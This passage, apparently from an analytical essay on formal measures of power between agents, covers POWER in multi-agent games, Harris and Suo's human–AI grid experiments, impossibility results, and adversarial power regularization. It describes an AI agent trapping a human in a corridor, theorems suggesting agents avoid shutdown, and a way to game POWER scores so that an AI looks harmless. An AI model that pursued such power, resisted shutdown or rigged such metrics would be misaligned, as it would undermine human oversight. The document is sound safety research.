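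Stavrianos and Turner give the example of a group project. Your POWER over the final product is highest if your teammates carry out whatever you ask and lowest if they sabotage everything you try. It is usually in between, because their goals only partly match yours.

In the gatekeeper example, W's type is the room it wants, and its reward is 1 if it gets there and 0 otherwise. Because W already plays as well as it can, its POWER equals its chance of reaching that room, which is 1 after Open, 1/2 after Half and 1/4 after Shut.

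POWER also ranks G's options when G can leave W either rooms 1 and 2 or only room 3. Suppose W wants room 3 with probability 0.7 and each of the other rooms with probability 0.1. W's POWER is 0.2 with rooms 1 and 2 and 0.7 with room 3, whereas empowerment would favour rooms 1 and 2.

G's POWER depends on what G's goals are about. If they concern only the position of the gate, G's POWER is 1 whether or not W is in the building. G might instead want W to end up in a particular room, drawn at random like W's own wish. G can get W into room 1 for certain by playing Shut, into room 2 half the time by playing Half, and into rooms 3 and 4 a quarter of the time each by playing Open. G's POWER is then (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4)/4 = 1/2. It would be 1/4 if W's room did not depend on G's move, so the other 1/4 comes from G's influence over W. POWER can therefore measure power over another agent, but only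 if whoever chooses the goal distribution includes goals about that agent.

When W obeys G's announcements, G can send W to any room by calling out its number, so G's POWER is 1, the maximum. W's POWER is also 1, because all the rooms are open. But they can't both get their way when they want different rooms. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any toppings just by suggesting them. Each friend has absolute power over the order, meaning that they can bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney expects more power for one person to mean less for another once people want different things and won't defer, but leaves the exact conditions to future work.

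### Competition and the sum of POWERs

Stavrianos and Turner's theorem is about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards add up to the same number c whatever their types and actions, so one player's gain is always a loss for someone else. In these games, the players' POWERs add up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium.

The proof is short. A strategy may spread its probability over several actions, and the best action is always at least as good as the average:

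$$\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a_i \sim \sigma_i(t_i)}\big[f_i(t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i})\big]$$

Average both sides over player i's types. The left side becomes the player's POWER, and the right side becomes the reward it actually expects. Adding up over all the players gives

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i, \sigma) \;\ge\; \sum_i \mathbb{E}[r_i] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i r_i\Big] = c$$

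The two sides are equal only if every player, whatever its type, puts all its probability on best actions. Each player's strategy is then a best response to the other players' strategies, so the players are at a Nash equilibrium.

Matching pennies is a simple example. Two players each show a coin. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and pays 1 if they don't, so c is 0. If both always show heads, the matcher's best reply is to keep showing heads, so its POWER is 1. The other player could win every round by switching to tails, so its POWER is also 1, and the sum is 2. If both show heads three quarters of the time, each could expect 1/2 from its best reply, and the sum is 1. If both show heads half the time, which is the game's only equilibrium, every reply earns 0 on average, and the sum is 0.

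The excess over c is the reward that players are failing to collect. When both show heads, the matcher gets 1 and cannot improve, while the other player gets −1 and could get 1, so the excess is 2. If only the matcher switches to an even mix of heads and tails, its own POWER stays at 1 because its opponent still always shows heads, but the opponent's POWER falls from 1 to 0. Playing better doesn't change a player's own POWER, but it lowers the opponent's by removing mistakes the opponent could exploit.

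Stavrianos and Turner use the term "power-scarcity" for the idea that gaining POWER tends to come at other players' expense. When players play badly, several of them can have a lot of POWER at once. There is less room for this as their play improves, and once they reach an equilibrium, one player can have more only if the others have less.

The proof uses the constant-sum assumption only in its last step. In any game, the players' total POWER is at least their total expected reward. At an equilibrium, each player's POWER equals its expected reward, so the totals are equal too. This is awkward for a measure of power, because among competent players POWER no longer distinguishes what an agent could get from what it does get.

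### Is the theorem obvious?

In a comment on the post, adamShimi found the theorem clean but obvious, because when players compete for a fixed total, better play by one leaves the others less able to get what they want. Turner replied that the formula had taken a long time to find and that the result was a surprise, since Turner had expected the POWERs in a constant-sum game to add up to a constant however the players behaved. Turner most valued being able to prove the familiar intuition that, past some point, one agent's gain in power must be another's loss, using the same notion of power as in the single-agent theorems.

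adamShimi warmed to the work after seeing why the sum can exceed c: POWER measures how well each player could do if everyone else stood still, not who will win. Another of adamShimi's complaints survives, namely that the definition requires the modeller to know the other players' strategies. W's POWER is 1 if G always opens the gate, but thirty years of open gates are also consistent with a strategy of shutting it tomorrow. Anyone who wants to compute people's POWER in the presence of an AI system has to predict what the system will do, and if they could do that reliably, they would have solved much of the safety problem already.

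Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the total rises as everyone plays worse, and suggested measuring a player's share of the total instead. Turner thought this would be misleading, because it would make a quantity look constant when it isn't, and defended the result on the grounds that worse play leaves more mistakes to exploit. Both have a point, because two beginners at chess each have a winning line available against the other but can't find it. Turner and colleagues' earlier variant addresses this by considering only policies the agent knows how to find. The total would still be at least c, since players can always find the strategies they already use, but the excess would include only improvements they can find.

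Turner also acknowledged that the definition leaves out the power to bully another player into a strategy. In Chicken, a driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel forces the other driver to swerve. The formula registers the resulting benefit, because the first driver's POWER is 3 when the second one swerves. But it takes both strategies as inputs, so it doesn't measure the bullying that produced them. This omission matters a good deal for a measure of dominance, since threats and commitments are among the main ways of dominating someone.

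Outside constant-sum games, power-scarcity is a conjecture. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that when all players have identical rewards, total POWER equals the total of everyone's best case, but this cannot hold for every set of strategies. Suppose two friends each get 2 if they both go to the beach, 1 if they both go to the park and 0 if they miss each other. When both go to the park, each has a POWER of 1, although the best case is 2, because a friend who switched to the beach alone would get 0.

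A follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in Terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), tries to fill the space between pure conflict and identical goals with a number for how well the players' interests fit together. It takes the highest total reward the group could achieve and subtracts the total if each player could separately have its favourite outcome:

$$\alpha = \max_a \sum_i u_i(a) - \sum_i \max_a u_i(a)$$

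Here $u_i(a)$ is player i's reward when the players take actions a. If everyone has the same favourite outcome, α is 0. In matching pennies it is 0 − 2 = −2. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, where two players do better if both cooperate but each gains by cheating, it is 4 − 6 = −2 with the rewards chosen there. The two scores are equal only because of how the rewards are scaled. The follow-up leaves open how α relates to POWER, so there is still no way to predict scarcity from the players' goals.

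### A human who learns first

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and Suo, 2022) avoids the choice between equilibria by making the agents learn in a fixed order. Agent H represents a human and agent A a powerful AI system. They move simultaneously on a grid, and a joint state consists of both their positions. The calculation has four steps.

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, one for H and one for A, from a joint distribution. The modeller can make the two identical, unrelated or anything in between.
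2. Train H to behave optimally for its reward function while A follows a fixed seed policy, which picks moves uniformly at random. At this point A is just part of H's natural surroundings.
3. Freeze H's policy and train A to behave optimally for its own reward function against the frozen H.
4. Let both agents follow these policies from each joint state, and average each agent's rewards over many draws of the reward functions.

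For H, the last step gives

$$\text{POWER}_H(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V_H^{\pi_H}(s \mid \pi_A) - R_H(s)\big]$$

where $V_H^{\pi_H}(s \mid \pi_A)$ is the total discounted reward H collects from state s when it follows its policy $\pi_H$ and A follows $\pi_A$. The formula for A is the same with the roles swapped. The scaling is that of the single-agent version.

The reasoning behind the order is that people learn much faster than nature evolves, and a powerful AI would learn much faster than people. Each agent therefore treats what it optimises against as fixed. The drawback is that H's POWER no longer involves a maximum. The formula measures how well H does against an optimising A when H uses the policy that was best without one. Stavrianos and Turner's definition would instead let H find its best reply to A.

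Harris and Suo then compute the correlation between the agents' POWERs across all joint states. A positive correlation means that situations that are good for one agent tend to be good for the other, while a negative one means that the agents have reason to compete over which situation they end up in.

The first grid has 3 × 3 cells, and the two agents can share a cell, so there are 81 joint states. When the agents have identical reward functions, the correlation between their POWERs is exactly 1, because they receive the same reward at every step. H then benefits more from A's freedom of movement than from its own, because A is the better planner and has the same goals. H's POWER is 0.9206 when H is in a corner and A is in the centre, and 0.9139 when they swap places.

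With statistically independent reward functions, the correlation between the agents' POWERs drops to about −0.5. H's POWER is highest when H is in the centre and A is in a corner, where A has the fewest moves. Harris and Suo call this instrumental misalignment by default, meaning that what is useful to one agent tends to be bad for the other even though their goals are unrelated. To see how much the goals must overlap to cancel this effect, they varied the correlation between the reward functions from 0 to 1. The correlation between the POWERs reached zero when the reward correlation was about 0.2.

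### Mazes and blocked corridors

The larger experiment uses a maze of 31 cells within a 7 × 7 square, and the agents' goals are independent throughout. Harris and Suo varied how far ahead the agents look and whether they may occupy the same cell. Each entry is the correlation between the agents' POWERs.

| Discount factor γ | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
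| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The ban on sharing a cell reduces the conflict between short-sighted agents. Each agent loses a possible move when the other is next to it, which lowers both agents' POWER and gives them a common interest in keeping apart. One example compares two states in which H is in the same cell, but A is either in the corridor cell next to H or at a junction further away, where A has more moves. When the agents can share a cell, H's POWER is 0.680 with A in the corridor and 0.653 with A at the junction. With the ban, H's POWER is lower with A in the corridor (0.640) than with A at the junction (0.651), because A in the corridor now blocks H's way.

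For far-sighted agents, the ban makes the conflict worse, for a reason very similar to the one in the gatekeeper example. The maze has a dead-end corridor in one corner. When H is inside it and A is two steps away from blocking the exit, A's POWER is at its highest and H's is low, because A can shut H in. When Harris and Suo varied the discount factor, they saw signs of this option appear fairly suddenly somewhere above 0.9. Less far-sighted agents gain nothing visible from being near the exit.

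Of these POWER calculations, this one comes closest to detecting power over another agent. Nobody told A to trap H or gave it a goal about trapping. A researcher can compare the two agents' POWERs state by state, find the states where one agent's advantage coincides with the other's loss, and look at the map to see why. An evaluator could use the same method in any environment small enough for the POWERs to be computed.

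### Where the negative correlation comes from

The overall correlation is harder to interpret than the blocked corridor, and it depends on several choices in the set-up, most importantly the order of learning. Suppose H can move to either of two cells in a single step. If A cannot move, each of H's moves leads to one known joint state. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the better of the two averages 2/3. If A might be in either of two cells next, H can only compare each move's average reward over A's two possible positions, because it learned while A was moving at random. Averages vary less than single rewards, so the better of the two averages is expected to be only 37/60, or about 0.62. H's POWER is therefore lower where A has more options, as in the experiments.

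But A's optimising doesn't harm H in this example. A's rewards are unrelated to H's, so on average the cell A picks is no worse for H than a random one, and H would get the same 0.62 if A moved at random. H loses because it can't predict A. If H learned last, it would know where A was going and would average 2/3 however many options A had. So for short-sighted agents, a negative correlation may arise just because one agent shares a space with another it can't predict, without any struggle between them. Far-sighted agents are different, because H does lose options when it is shut in, and better predictions would help only if H used them to avoid the corridor.

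The set-up also assumes that A is superior to H. H learns as if A had no goals and cannot adjust once A starts pursuing its goals, while A knows H's policy perfectly. Harris and Suo present this as a simplification suited to the extreme case of an AI that learns far faster than people. Because the experiments assume A's dominance, they cannot show how it arises, and the method doesn't apply to two agents of roughly equal ability.

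Although the agents' goals are independent, the program draws a separate reward for every joint state, so H cares as much about A's position as about its own. People with unrelated goals usually don't care much about each other's exact location. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, then in the version where they can share cells, neither could affect the other and the correlation would be zero. H prefers states that restrict A because H has a stake in A's position. Two agents competing for the same food or electricity would have a stake of this kind, but two hobbyists in separate sheds would not.

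The seed policy also affects the results. In early tests, H coped less well with an optimised A if it had first learned alongside a predictable A rather than a random one, because an H that has only met a predictable A makes precise plans that fail when A's behaviour changes. Harris and Suo used the random seed policy for all their reported multi-agent results. Gladstone AI, where they did the work, has released the code as POWERplay so that others can vary such choices, and calls the findings suggestive early results.

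The figure of 0.2 depends on how Harris and Suo modelled partly aligned goals. They mixed identical and unrelated goals, so at a reward correlation of 0.2, A has the same goals as H in one draw out of five and unrelated goals in the other four. An AI that always shared some of a person's goals could have the same correlation and behave quite differently. Even with a high correlation, the result could be disastrous if the AI's favourite outcome is the person's worst. Harris and Suo accept that correlation is too crude a measure of alignment for real applications, so 0.2 should not be taken as the amount of alignment an AI system needs.

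Finally, a negative correlation between two agents' POWERs does not imply that either has power over the other. Suppose two gardens lie on either side of a high wall, and the sun reaches one in the morning and the other in the afternoon. The hours that are good for one gardener are bad for the other, so the correlation is strongly negative, but neither gardener controls the sunlight. Attributing a loss of POWER to an agent requires changing only that agent's behaviour and measuring how the other's POWER changes, as with Open, Half and Shut.

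### Why no measure ranks every situation

All these calculations need a distribution of goals. Tarsney asks how much can be established without choosing a particular one. In Tarsney's model, an agent's situation is the set of lotteries it can bring about. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One situation gives more power than another if it makes a wider range of lotteries available. Tarsney judges such a ranking by whether an agent with unknown goals would tend to choose the higher-ranked situation.

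Tarsney makes only weak assumptions about those unknown goals: no outcome is more likely than another to be the favourite, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. Tarsney proves that if one situation offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, such an agent is more likely to choose the larger set. The gatekeeper example meets this condition, since each more open gate adds rooms without removing any. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

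Most real choices involve giving something up, so neither set contains the other. One can then try relabelling the outcomes. Rooms 1 and 2 together contain a relabelled copy of room 3, so if we know nothing about an agent's wishes, it is at least as likely to pick the pair as room 3. But relabelling doesn't always help. Suppose one option is a lottery with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3, and another offers a choice between the lotteries 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. The second option contains a relabelled copy of the first plus an extra lottery. Agents who prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 take the first option, and those who prefer outcome 2 take the second. The two kinds of agent are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make the second option more likely to be chosen than the first.

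Tarsney's main negative result is that no complete ranking passes the test, whether it comes from POWER, empowerment or any other formula. The proof compares two kinds of control, a veto and a boost, for an agent who is easy to please and one who is hard to please. With four possible outcomes, a veto lets the agent rule out one, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

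| Agent | Expected utility with a veto | Expected utility with a boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection from the one bad outcome and prefers the veto. The second wants the best possible chance of the one good outcome and prefers the boost. A population made up almost entirely of one kind or the other is consistent with Tarsney's assumptions, so whichever way a ranking orders the veto and the boost, there is some population whose members mostly choose the opposite. (The result does not stop anyone from computing POWER for both, but the order then depends on the chosen distribution of goals.)

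The result matters when measuring people's power over time. Suppose an AI system takes away someone's ability to steer towards their favourite outcomes but gives them a reliable veto over the worst ones. Whether that person has lost or gained power depends on how demanding they are, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone, without information about what people want.

An important exception is that being able to bring about any outcome with certainty is at least as good as any other situation for every possible goal, and being nearly able to do so is nearly as good. Comparisons are therefore most reliable when one agent controls almost everything. This helps in detecting an outright takeover, but much less in detecting gradual shifts in control, where each step trades some options for others.

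### What high POWER implies about behaviour

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that theorems about POWER don't show that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. Three of the paper's objections also bear on the definitions themselves.

An agent has high POWER when it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Thorstad points out that an agent might want POWER in order to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. A high score for an AI system is therefore not evidence that people have lost anything. The multi-agent versions partly answer this objection because they measure people's POWER separately. In Harris and Suo's runs with identical goals, A has high POWER in exactly the states where H does. The human's POWER is the score to monitor, because the AI's POWER alone does not distinguish this case from the blocked corridor.

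Thorstad's next objection is to counting states. Turner and colleagues' theorems imply that most goals favour avoiding shutdown, because an agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, while a running agent can reach many. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most goals favour going there. Thorstad argues that if AI systems would go there, the danger is easy to fix. If they would not, because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would do.

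The same method works on W. Suppose we divide room 1 into 97 marked spots, count each of the other three rooms as one place, and draw W's goal uniformly from the resulting 100 places. If G plays Shut, W's POWER is 0.97 instead of 0.25, although the building hasn't changed. POWER is only as good as the modeller's judgement about which differences between states matter to anyone. Someone who wanted an AI system to look harmless could inflate people's scores by describing their remaining options in great detail.

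The last objection is that we can infer little about any actual agent from a claim about most possible goals. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could, mathematically, have had the reverse preferences and robbed her. It doesn't follow that this person came close to being a robber, because upbringing and moral learning don't produce preferences at random. Thorstad argues that training likewise makes some goals far more likely than others in an AI system, and mentions asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. The model refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence about behaviour, since a system can describe the right action and still do something else, but the general point that goals are not assigned at random is sound. Turner has since added a related warning to the 2021 post, which treats reward functions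 as specifying an agent's goals. Turner now regards this as a misconception about how AI training works. Rewards adjust a system's behaviour during training, and the system need not come to want reward.

The objection is much stronger against averaging over an AI system's goals than against averaging over a person's. We use the average over an AI's goals to predict what it will want, and Harris and Suo's "default" of independent goals would be a poor prediction if training made its goals resemble or oppose ours. Averaging over a person's goals needn't involve a prediction. Oberman would still object that each person has only one set of preferences, but preferences change. Even if W has wanted room 1 every day so far, it may want room 3 tomorrow, and G's move will decide whether it can go there.

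## Power as the ability to lower another agent's reward

A more direct way to measure G's power over W is to calculate how much worse off G could make W. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define such a measure for teams of agents that learn to work together. They want to avoid single points of failure. An assembly line produces more than the same workers would if each made whole products alone, but when one worker stops, the line stops. The effect on the others is about the same whether that worker has broken down, come under an attacker's control or gained a reason to pursue a different goal. Limiting the harm that any one member can do protects the team in all of these cases.

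Suppose the game is in state s and π stands for the policies of all the agents. The one-step adversarial power of agent j over agent i is

$$\text{power}(i,j \mid s,\pi) = \Big(r + \mathbb{E}\big[U_i(s',\pi)\big]\Big) - \min_{a_j}\Big(r_{a_j} + \mathbb{E}\big[U_i(s'_{a_j},\pi)\big]\Big)$$

The first bracket is i's expected return if every agent follows its usual policy. It adds the reward r at this step to the total reward $U_i$ that i can expect from the next state s′. The second is i's expected return if j takes whichever action $a_j$ is worst for i, then goes back to its usual policy at the next step. Agent i's policy is the same in both.

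Harm that j cannot avoid doesn't count. In one of Li and Dennis's examples, player 2 loses 8, 9 or 10 depending only on its own move. Player 1 therefore has no power over player 2, even though player 2 always loses.

Because j can act adversarially for only one step, the measure can greatly understate its power when causing harm takes more than one step. For example, if G had to turn a crank two steps in a row to close the gate, and its usual policy was to turn the crank back, its adversarial power over W would be zero. Li and Dennis leave longer attacks to future work.

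### Paying for protection

Li and Dennis illustrate the measure with the Attack-Defense game, in which two players each choose X, Y or Z at the same time. The game is symmetric, and the table gives the row player's reward.

| | Other plays X | Other plays Y | Other plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play X | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Play Y | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Play Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both players care only about reward, both play X and get 3. But a player who chooses X could lose all 3 if the other switched to Z, so the other has a power of 3 over that player. A player who chooses Y gets only 2, but the other player can't reduce that reward.

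Li and Dennis have each agent maximise its reward minus λ times the power others have over it, where λ is a weight the designer chooses. If the other player plays X, playing X scores 3 − 3λ and playing Y scores 2. The scores are equal at λ = 1/3, and Y is better for any larger λ.

A larger version of the game has more degrees of caution. The last column follows from the reward and power of each action.

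| Action | Reward | Other player's power | Best if λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | below 0.2 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 1.25 | 0.4 to 0.67 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 to 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | above 1 |

Each move down the table lowers reward by half a unit. The first move removes 2.5 units of the other player's power and the last removes only 0.5, so the final step to complete safety requires giving up five times as much reward per unit of power removed.

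When there are more than two agents, Li and Dennis average the power of all the others. This is odd given their concern about single points of failure, because in a team of 101, one member who could destroy everything would add only a hundredth of that loss to the average. Using the maximum instead would avoid this problem. They leave open how best to combine the numbers.

Li and Dennis apply the penalty in every state, including those the team reaches only after something has gone wrong. If the penalty covered only the opening state, a team that had avoided an assembly line because of it would go back to the assembly line after one agent misbehaved. The formula allows for a single bad step, so once that step was in the past, the others would have no further reason to avoid depending on the agent that took it.

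### Why an equilibrium exists

Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in any finite game, but it assumes that each outcome has a fixed payoff. With the penalty, an agent's score also depends on what the others could have done, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. Li and Dennis therefore construct a second game with a saboteur. With probability p, the saboteur takes over one of the agent's co-players for one step and acts to lower the agent's reward as much as possible.

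In the Attack-Defense game with a saboteur, playing X earns 3 with probability 1 − p and 0 with probability p. The average is 3 − 3p, which equals the penalised score when λ = p. The game with the saboteur is an ordinary game, so Nash's theorem applies, and Li and Dennis carry its equilibrium over to the original game. They conclude that every finite Markov game has a set of policies in which each agent balances reward and exposure as well as it can, given the others' policies.

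The argument also lets us read λ as the chance that a colleague turns against you. In a single-step game, λ equals p exactly. Over T steps, the saboteur can still sabotage only one step, so each step's power has weight p/T, and p would have to be λT for that weight to equal λ.

### Training cooks not to depend on each other

Li and Dennis propose two training methods. In Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR), the program picks one agent to learn and another to act as the saboteur at the start of each practice run. At every step, with probability λ, it replaces the saboteur's action with a harmful one. Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) instead subtracts λ times the co-player's power from the learner's reward at every step. PRIM needs a simulator that can rewind, because the program has to calculate what would have happened if the co-player had taken the action most harmful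 to the learner. In both methods, a separate neural network learns which action that is.

The main tests use a kitchen modelled on the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes. They share a nearby pot, and each has a private pot further away. In 105 steps the cooks can make nine soups if one uses the shared pot and the other a private one, eight if both use private pots, and seven if they form an assembly line. However, the nine-soup arrangement leaves the cook at the shared pot vulnerable, because the other can walk past and drop in the wrong ingredient, which nobody can remove.

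In a second version, called Explosion, the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing them carries a penalty of 100,000. Li and Dennis set λ to 0.25 in the ordinary kitchen and 0.0001 in Explosion. The table gives averages over five trials.

| Kitchen | Training | Task reward | Power over cook 1 | Power over cook 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reward only | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 |
| Ordinary | SBPR | 94.2 | 118.4 | 71.1 |
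| Ordinary | PRIM | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 |
| Explosion | Reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosion | SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Explosion | PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

In the ordinary kitchen, PRIM earned about 10% less reward and reduced the power over each cook by about 60%. The power figures are sums over all steps, so a soup that is vulnerable for ten steps counts ten times. The total can therefore be twice the reward, and it is not the amount one cook could take from the other.

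The methods differ more clearly in Explosion. With λ at 0.0001, SBPR sabotages a step in only about one practice run in a hundred, so the cooks rarely get to learn from it. Even after much tuning, the combined power over the two cooks ended up about as high as with no penalty. When Li and Dennis replaced the learned saboteur with one that always used whatever was in front of it, the power fell to around 200, but the reward also fell, to 65.5. PRIM calculates the possible loss at every step and reached a safe arrangement while giving up the same 10% of the reward as before.

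The cooks share a single reward, so a cook who wastes a step lowers the other's reward as well as its own. This counts as power over the other cook even if they never touch the same pot, which may be why some power remains after training. Li and Dennis's theory covers agents with conflicting rewards, but the kitchen experiments don't test that case.

### Messages that do harm

Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024), in *The Power in Communication*, extend the measure to agents that send each other messages. Like the announcer's calls, a message can do harm purely through the receiver's reaction. Their "modified power" is the receiver's expected return given the message it received, minus its expected return if the sender had sent the worst possible message. Using this measure as a penalty in training encourages agents to rely less on messages. Piazza and colleagues call a message misaligned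 if it makes the receiver do worse, whether or not anyone intended that.

In one test, a blue agent and a red agent each control a door, and blue does best if both doors open as early as possible. A third agent tells blue whether red is on blue's side. When everyone cooperates, blue without the penalty trusts the message and opens its door at once, for a reward of 1. With the penalty, it waits one more step to see what red does, which halves its reward. When the messenger lies, blue averages 0.497 with the penalty and 0.368 without it. An agent trained against a lying messenger averages only slightly more, 0.499.

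In the other test, three predators look for prey on a 5 × 5 grid, and each can see only the cells next to it. Predators trained without the penalty always succeeded when they cooperated and exchanged messages. Their success rate fell to 84% when the researchers switched the messages off, and to zero when the predators competed with messages on. Predators trained with the penalty succeeded every time in all three conditions.

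Those predators did well without messages, so they had never really needed them. Piazza and colleagues chose tasks with more than one acceptable solution, because otherwise there is no better behaviour for the penalty to encourage. For example, if only the announcer can see which rooms are on fire, a W that learns to ignore the announcements will sometimes enter a burning room.

When there is no fire, the penalty works as intended. Suppose G always calls out the room W wants. If W obeys, G could send it somewhere else, so G's adversarial power is 1 and W's penalised score is 1 − λ. If W walks to the room without listening, its penalised score is 1. Any positive λ is therefore enough to make W stop obeying.

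Piazza and colleagues also warn that adding up individuals' power can miss what a coalition can do. If either of two guards can let W through, neither can keep W out alone, so each has an adversarial power of zero, even though they can keep W out together.

### The gate that is already shut

In the gatekeeper example, W's reward is again 1 for the room it wants and 0 otherwise. Suppose G's policy is Open. If W wants room 1, it gets that room whatever G does, so G's adversarial power over it is 0, even though Shut would take away three of its options. If W wants any other room, G could switch to Shut and reduce W's reward from 1 to 0, so G's adversarial power is 1. Averaged over W's four possible goals, G's adversarial power is 3/4.

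When G's policy is Shut, W gets room 1 if it wants it, which G cannot prevent, and already gets nothing if it wants any other room. G cannot lower W's reward any further, so its adversarial power is 0 for every goal. Under Half, G can lower W's reward further only if W wants room 2, and its average adversarial power is 1/4.

If G closes the gate in stages, its measured power over W falls from 3/4 to 1/4 to 0 while W loses nearly all its reward, because the measure tracks how much more G could lower W's reward. This suits Li and Dennis, who want to protect a working team from a sudden failure, since a colleague who is already doing the maximum damage cannot make things worse. But an evaluator who used the measure to look for power already in use would get the lowest reading when the damage was greatest.

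Penalising G directly for its adversarial power over W could have worse consequences, because G could escape the penalty by shutting the gate. Li and Dennis avoid this by applying the penalty to W, the agent at risk, and weighing it against W's reward. W then scores 1 − ¾λ after Open, ½ − ¼λ after Half and ¼ after Shut. W prefers the open gate when λ is below 1 and the shut gate when λ is above 1. At exactly 1, all three scores are ¼.

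An obvious fix is to compare G's current action with both the best and the worst action for W. All figures are averages over W's goals.

| G's policy | Could still take (current minus worst) | Already withholding (best minus current) | Whole range (best minus worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Half | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Shut | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The range is 3/4 whatever G does, so it registers G's power even when the gate is shut. It is still zero when player 2 always loses 8, 9 or 10, because player 1 has no action that is better for player 2. The range alone doesn't show whether G is using its power, but the other two columns do, so an evaluator should report them with the range.

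*Mapping Power Relations* (2025) defines a similar range for games in general. It takes player j's payoff when player i wants only to help j, subtracts j's payoff when i wants only to harm j, averages this difference over what the other players might want, and divides by the total range of payoffs j could receive. W gets 1 on average from a G that wants only to help and 1/4 from one that wants only to harm, and W's payoff can range from 0 to 1, so the result is again 3/4.

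This repair wrongly treats not giving as taking. A millionaire who has never met W could transform W's life with a cheque, so the range is enormous, and the millionaire counts as withholding a fortune every day that no cheque is written. Few people would call that an exercise of power. To separate the millionaire from the gatekeeper, we need a baseline, meaning the position W would count as neither a favour nor a harm.

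The political scientist David Baldwin faced the same problem in distinguishing rewards from punishments. In *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), he proposes measuring both against the position a person expects to be in just before someone tries to influence them. A bonus of $100 is then a punishment for someone who expected $200. By this standard, G harms W by shutting the gate if W expected to find it open.

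But the person with power can change what the other person expects. In Baldwin's example, A tips the boat that A and B are sitting in and offers to stop if B will row. The offer is attractive only because A is tipping the boat. *Power and Social Exchange* (Baldwin 1978) adds that hostages sometimes thank their captors for letting them live. W would likewise see Half as a kindness after finding the gate shut for years, so a baseline of expectations eventually fails in the same case as adversarial power.

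Another possible baseline is the number of rooms W would have if G didn't exist. If the rooms are public, W would have all four, so Shut takes away three. If G built the place, W would have none, so even Shut leaves it one room better off. The choice between these baselines depends on who is entitled to the rooms, which can't be settled mathematically.

### What it costs to use power

Adversarial power also leaves out how much reward the attacker loses by attacking. In the Attack-Defense game, a player who uses Z against X gets a reward of 0 instead of 3. If Z gave the attacker 3, the victim's possible loss would be the same, but a selfish opponent would be far more likely to inflict it. Li and Dennis can reasonably ignore this because a malfunctioning agent doesn't weigh its own losses, but the omission matters more if the concern is an agent that deliberately pursues its own goals.

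Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, criticised Dahl and others for measuring power only by the changes A can cause in B's behaviour. In Dahl's example, a teacher's threat to fail Jones raised the chance of his reading a book by 0.98. That figure is the same whether the teacher can fail students freely or would lose their job for it. Harsanyi therefore added two quantities. The costs of A's power are what A gives up to acquire or use it, and the strength of A's power is what it would cost B to refuse. For cases in which each side can put pressure on the other, Harsanyi developed a separate measure based on bargaining theory.

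Baldwin's examples show that people can give up or risk very different amounts to achieve the same effect. Someone who wants a loaf of bread could pull a gun on the shopkeeper, beg on their knees, offer a million dollars or pay the price on the label. A slow driver can make everyone behind late for work, but must risk being late too.

Effort and tolls also explain how a threat can work without anyone carrying it out. Suppose G threatens to shut the gate unless W pays a toll of 0.3, in the same units as W's reward. Shutting the gate would take G 0.2 units of effort. If W wants room 1, it refuses, because a shut gate doesn't hurt it. If W wants any other room, it can pay and end up with 0.7 or refuse and get nothing, so it pays, and G keeps the gate open without spending any effort.

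If W's goal changes from day to day, G collects the toll on three days out of four. On the fourth, W refuses, and G either loses 0.2 by shutting the gate, which hurts nobody, or does nothing. Even if G always shuts the gate after a refusal, it gains 0.225 − 0.05 = 0.175 a day on average. This assumes that W believes the threat. Once W has refused, shutting the gate brings G no toll that day, so G has a reason to do it only if it wants W to believe the threat the next day. If shutting the gate lowered G's reward by 5 instead of 0.2, W would have good reason to doubt the threat and refuse to pay.

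Baldwin observes that threats tend to cost more when they fail, while promises tend to cost more when they succeed. If G had promised to pay W for a favour, it would owe money every time W complied. Governments can therefore afford to enforce laws with threats, since punishing the few who disobey is much cheaper than rewarding the many who obey. Making a threat bigger than necessary can even be worthwhile, because it is then more likely to work and so less likely to have to be carried out.

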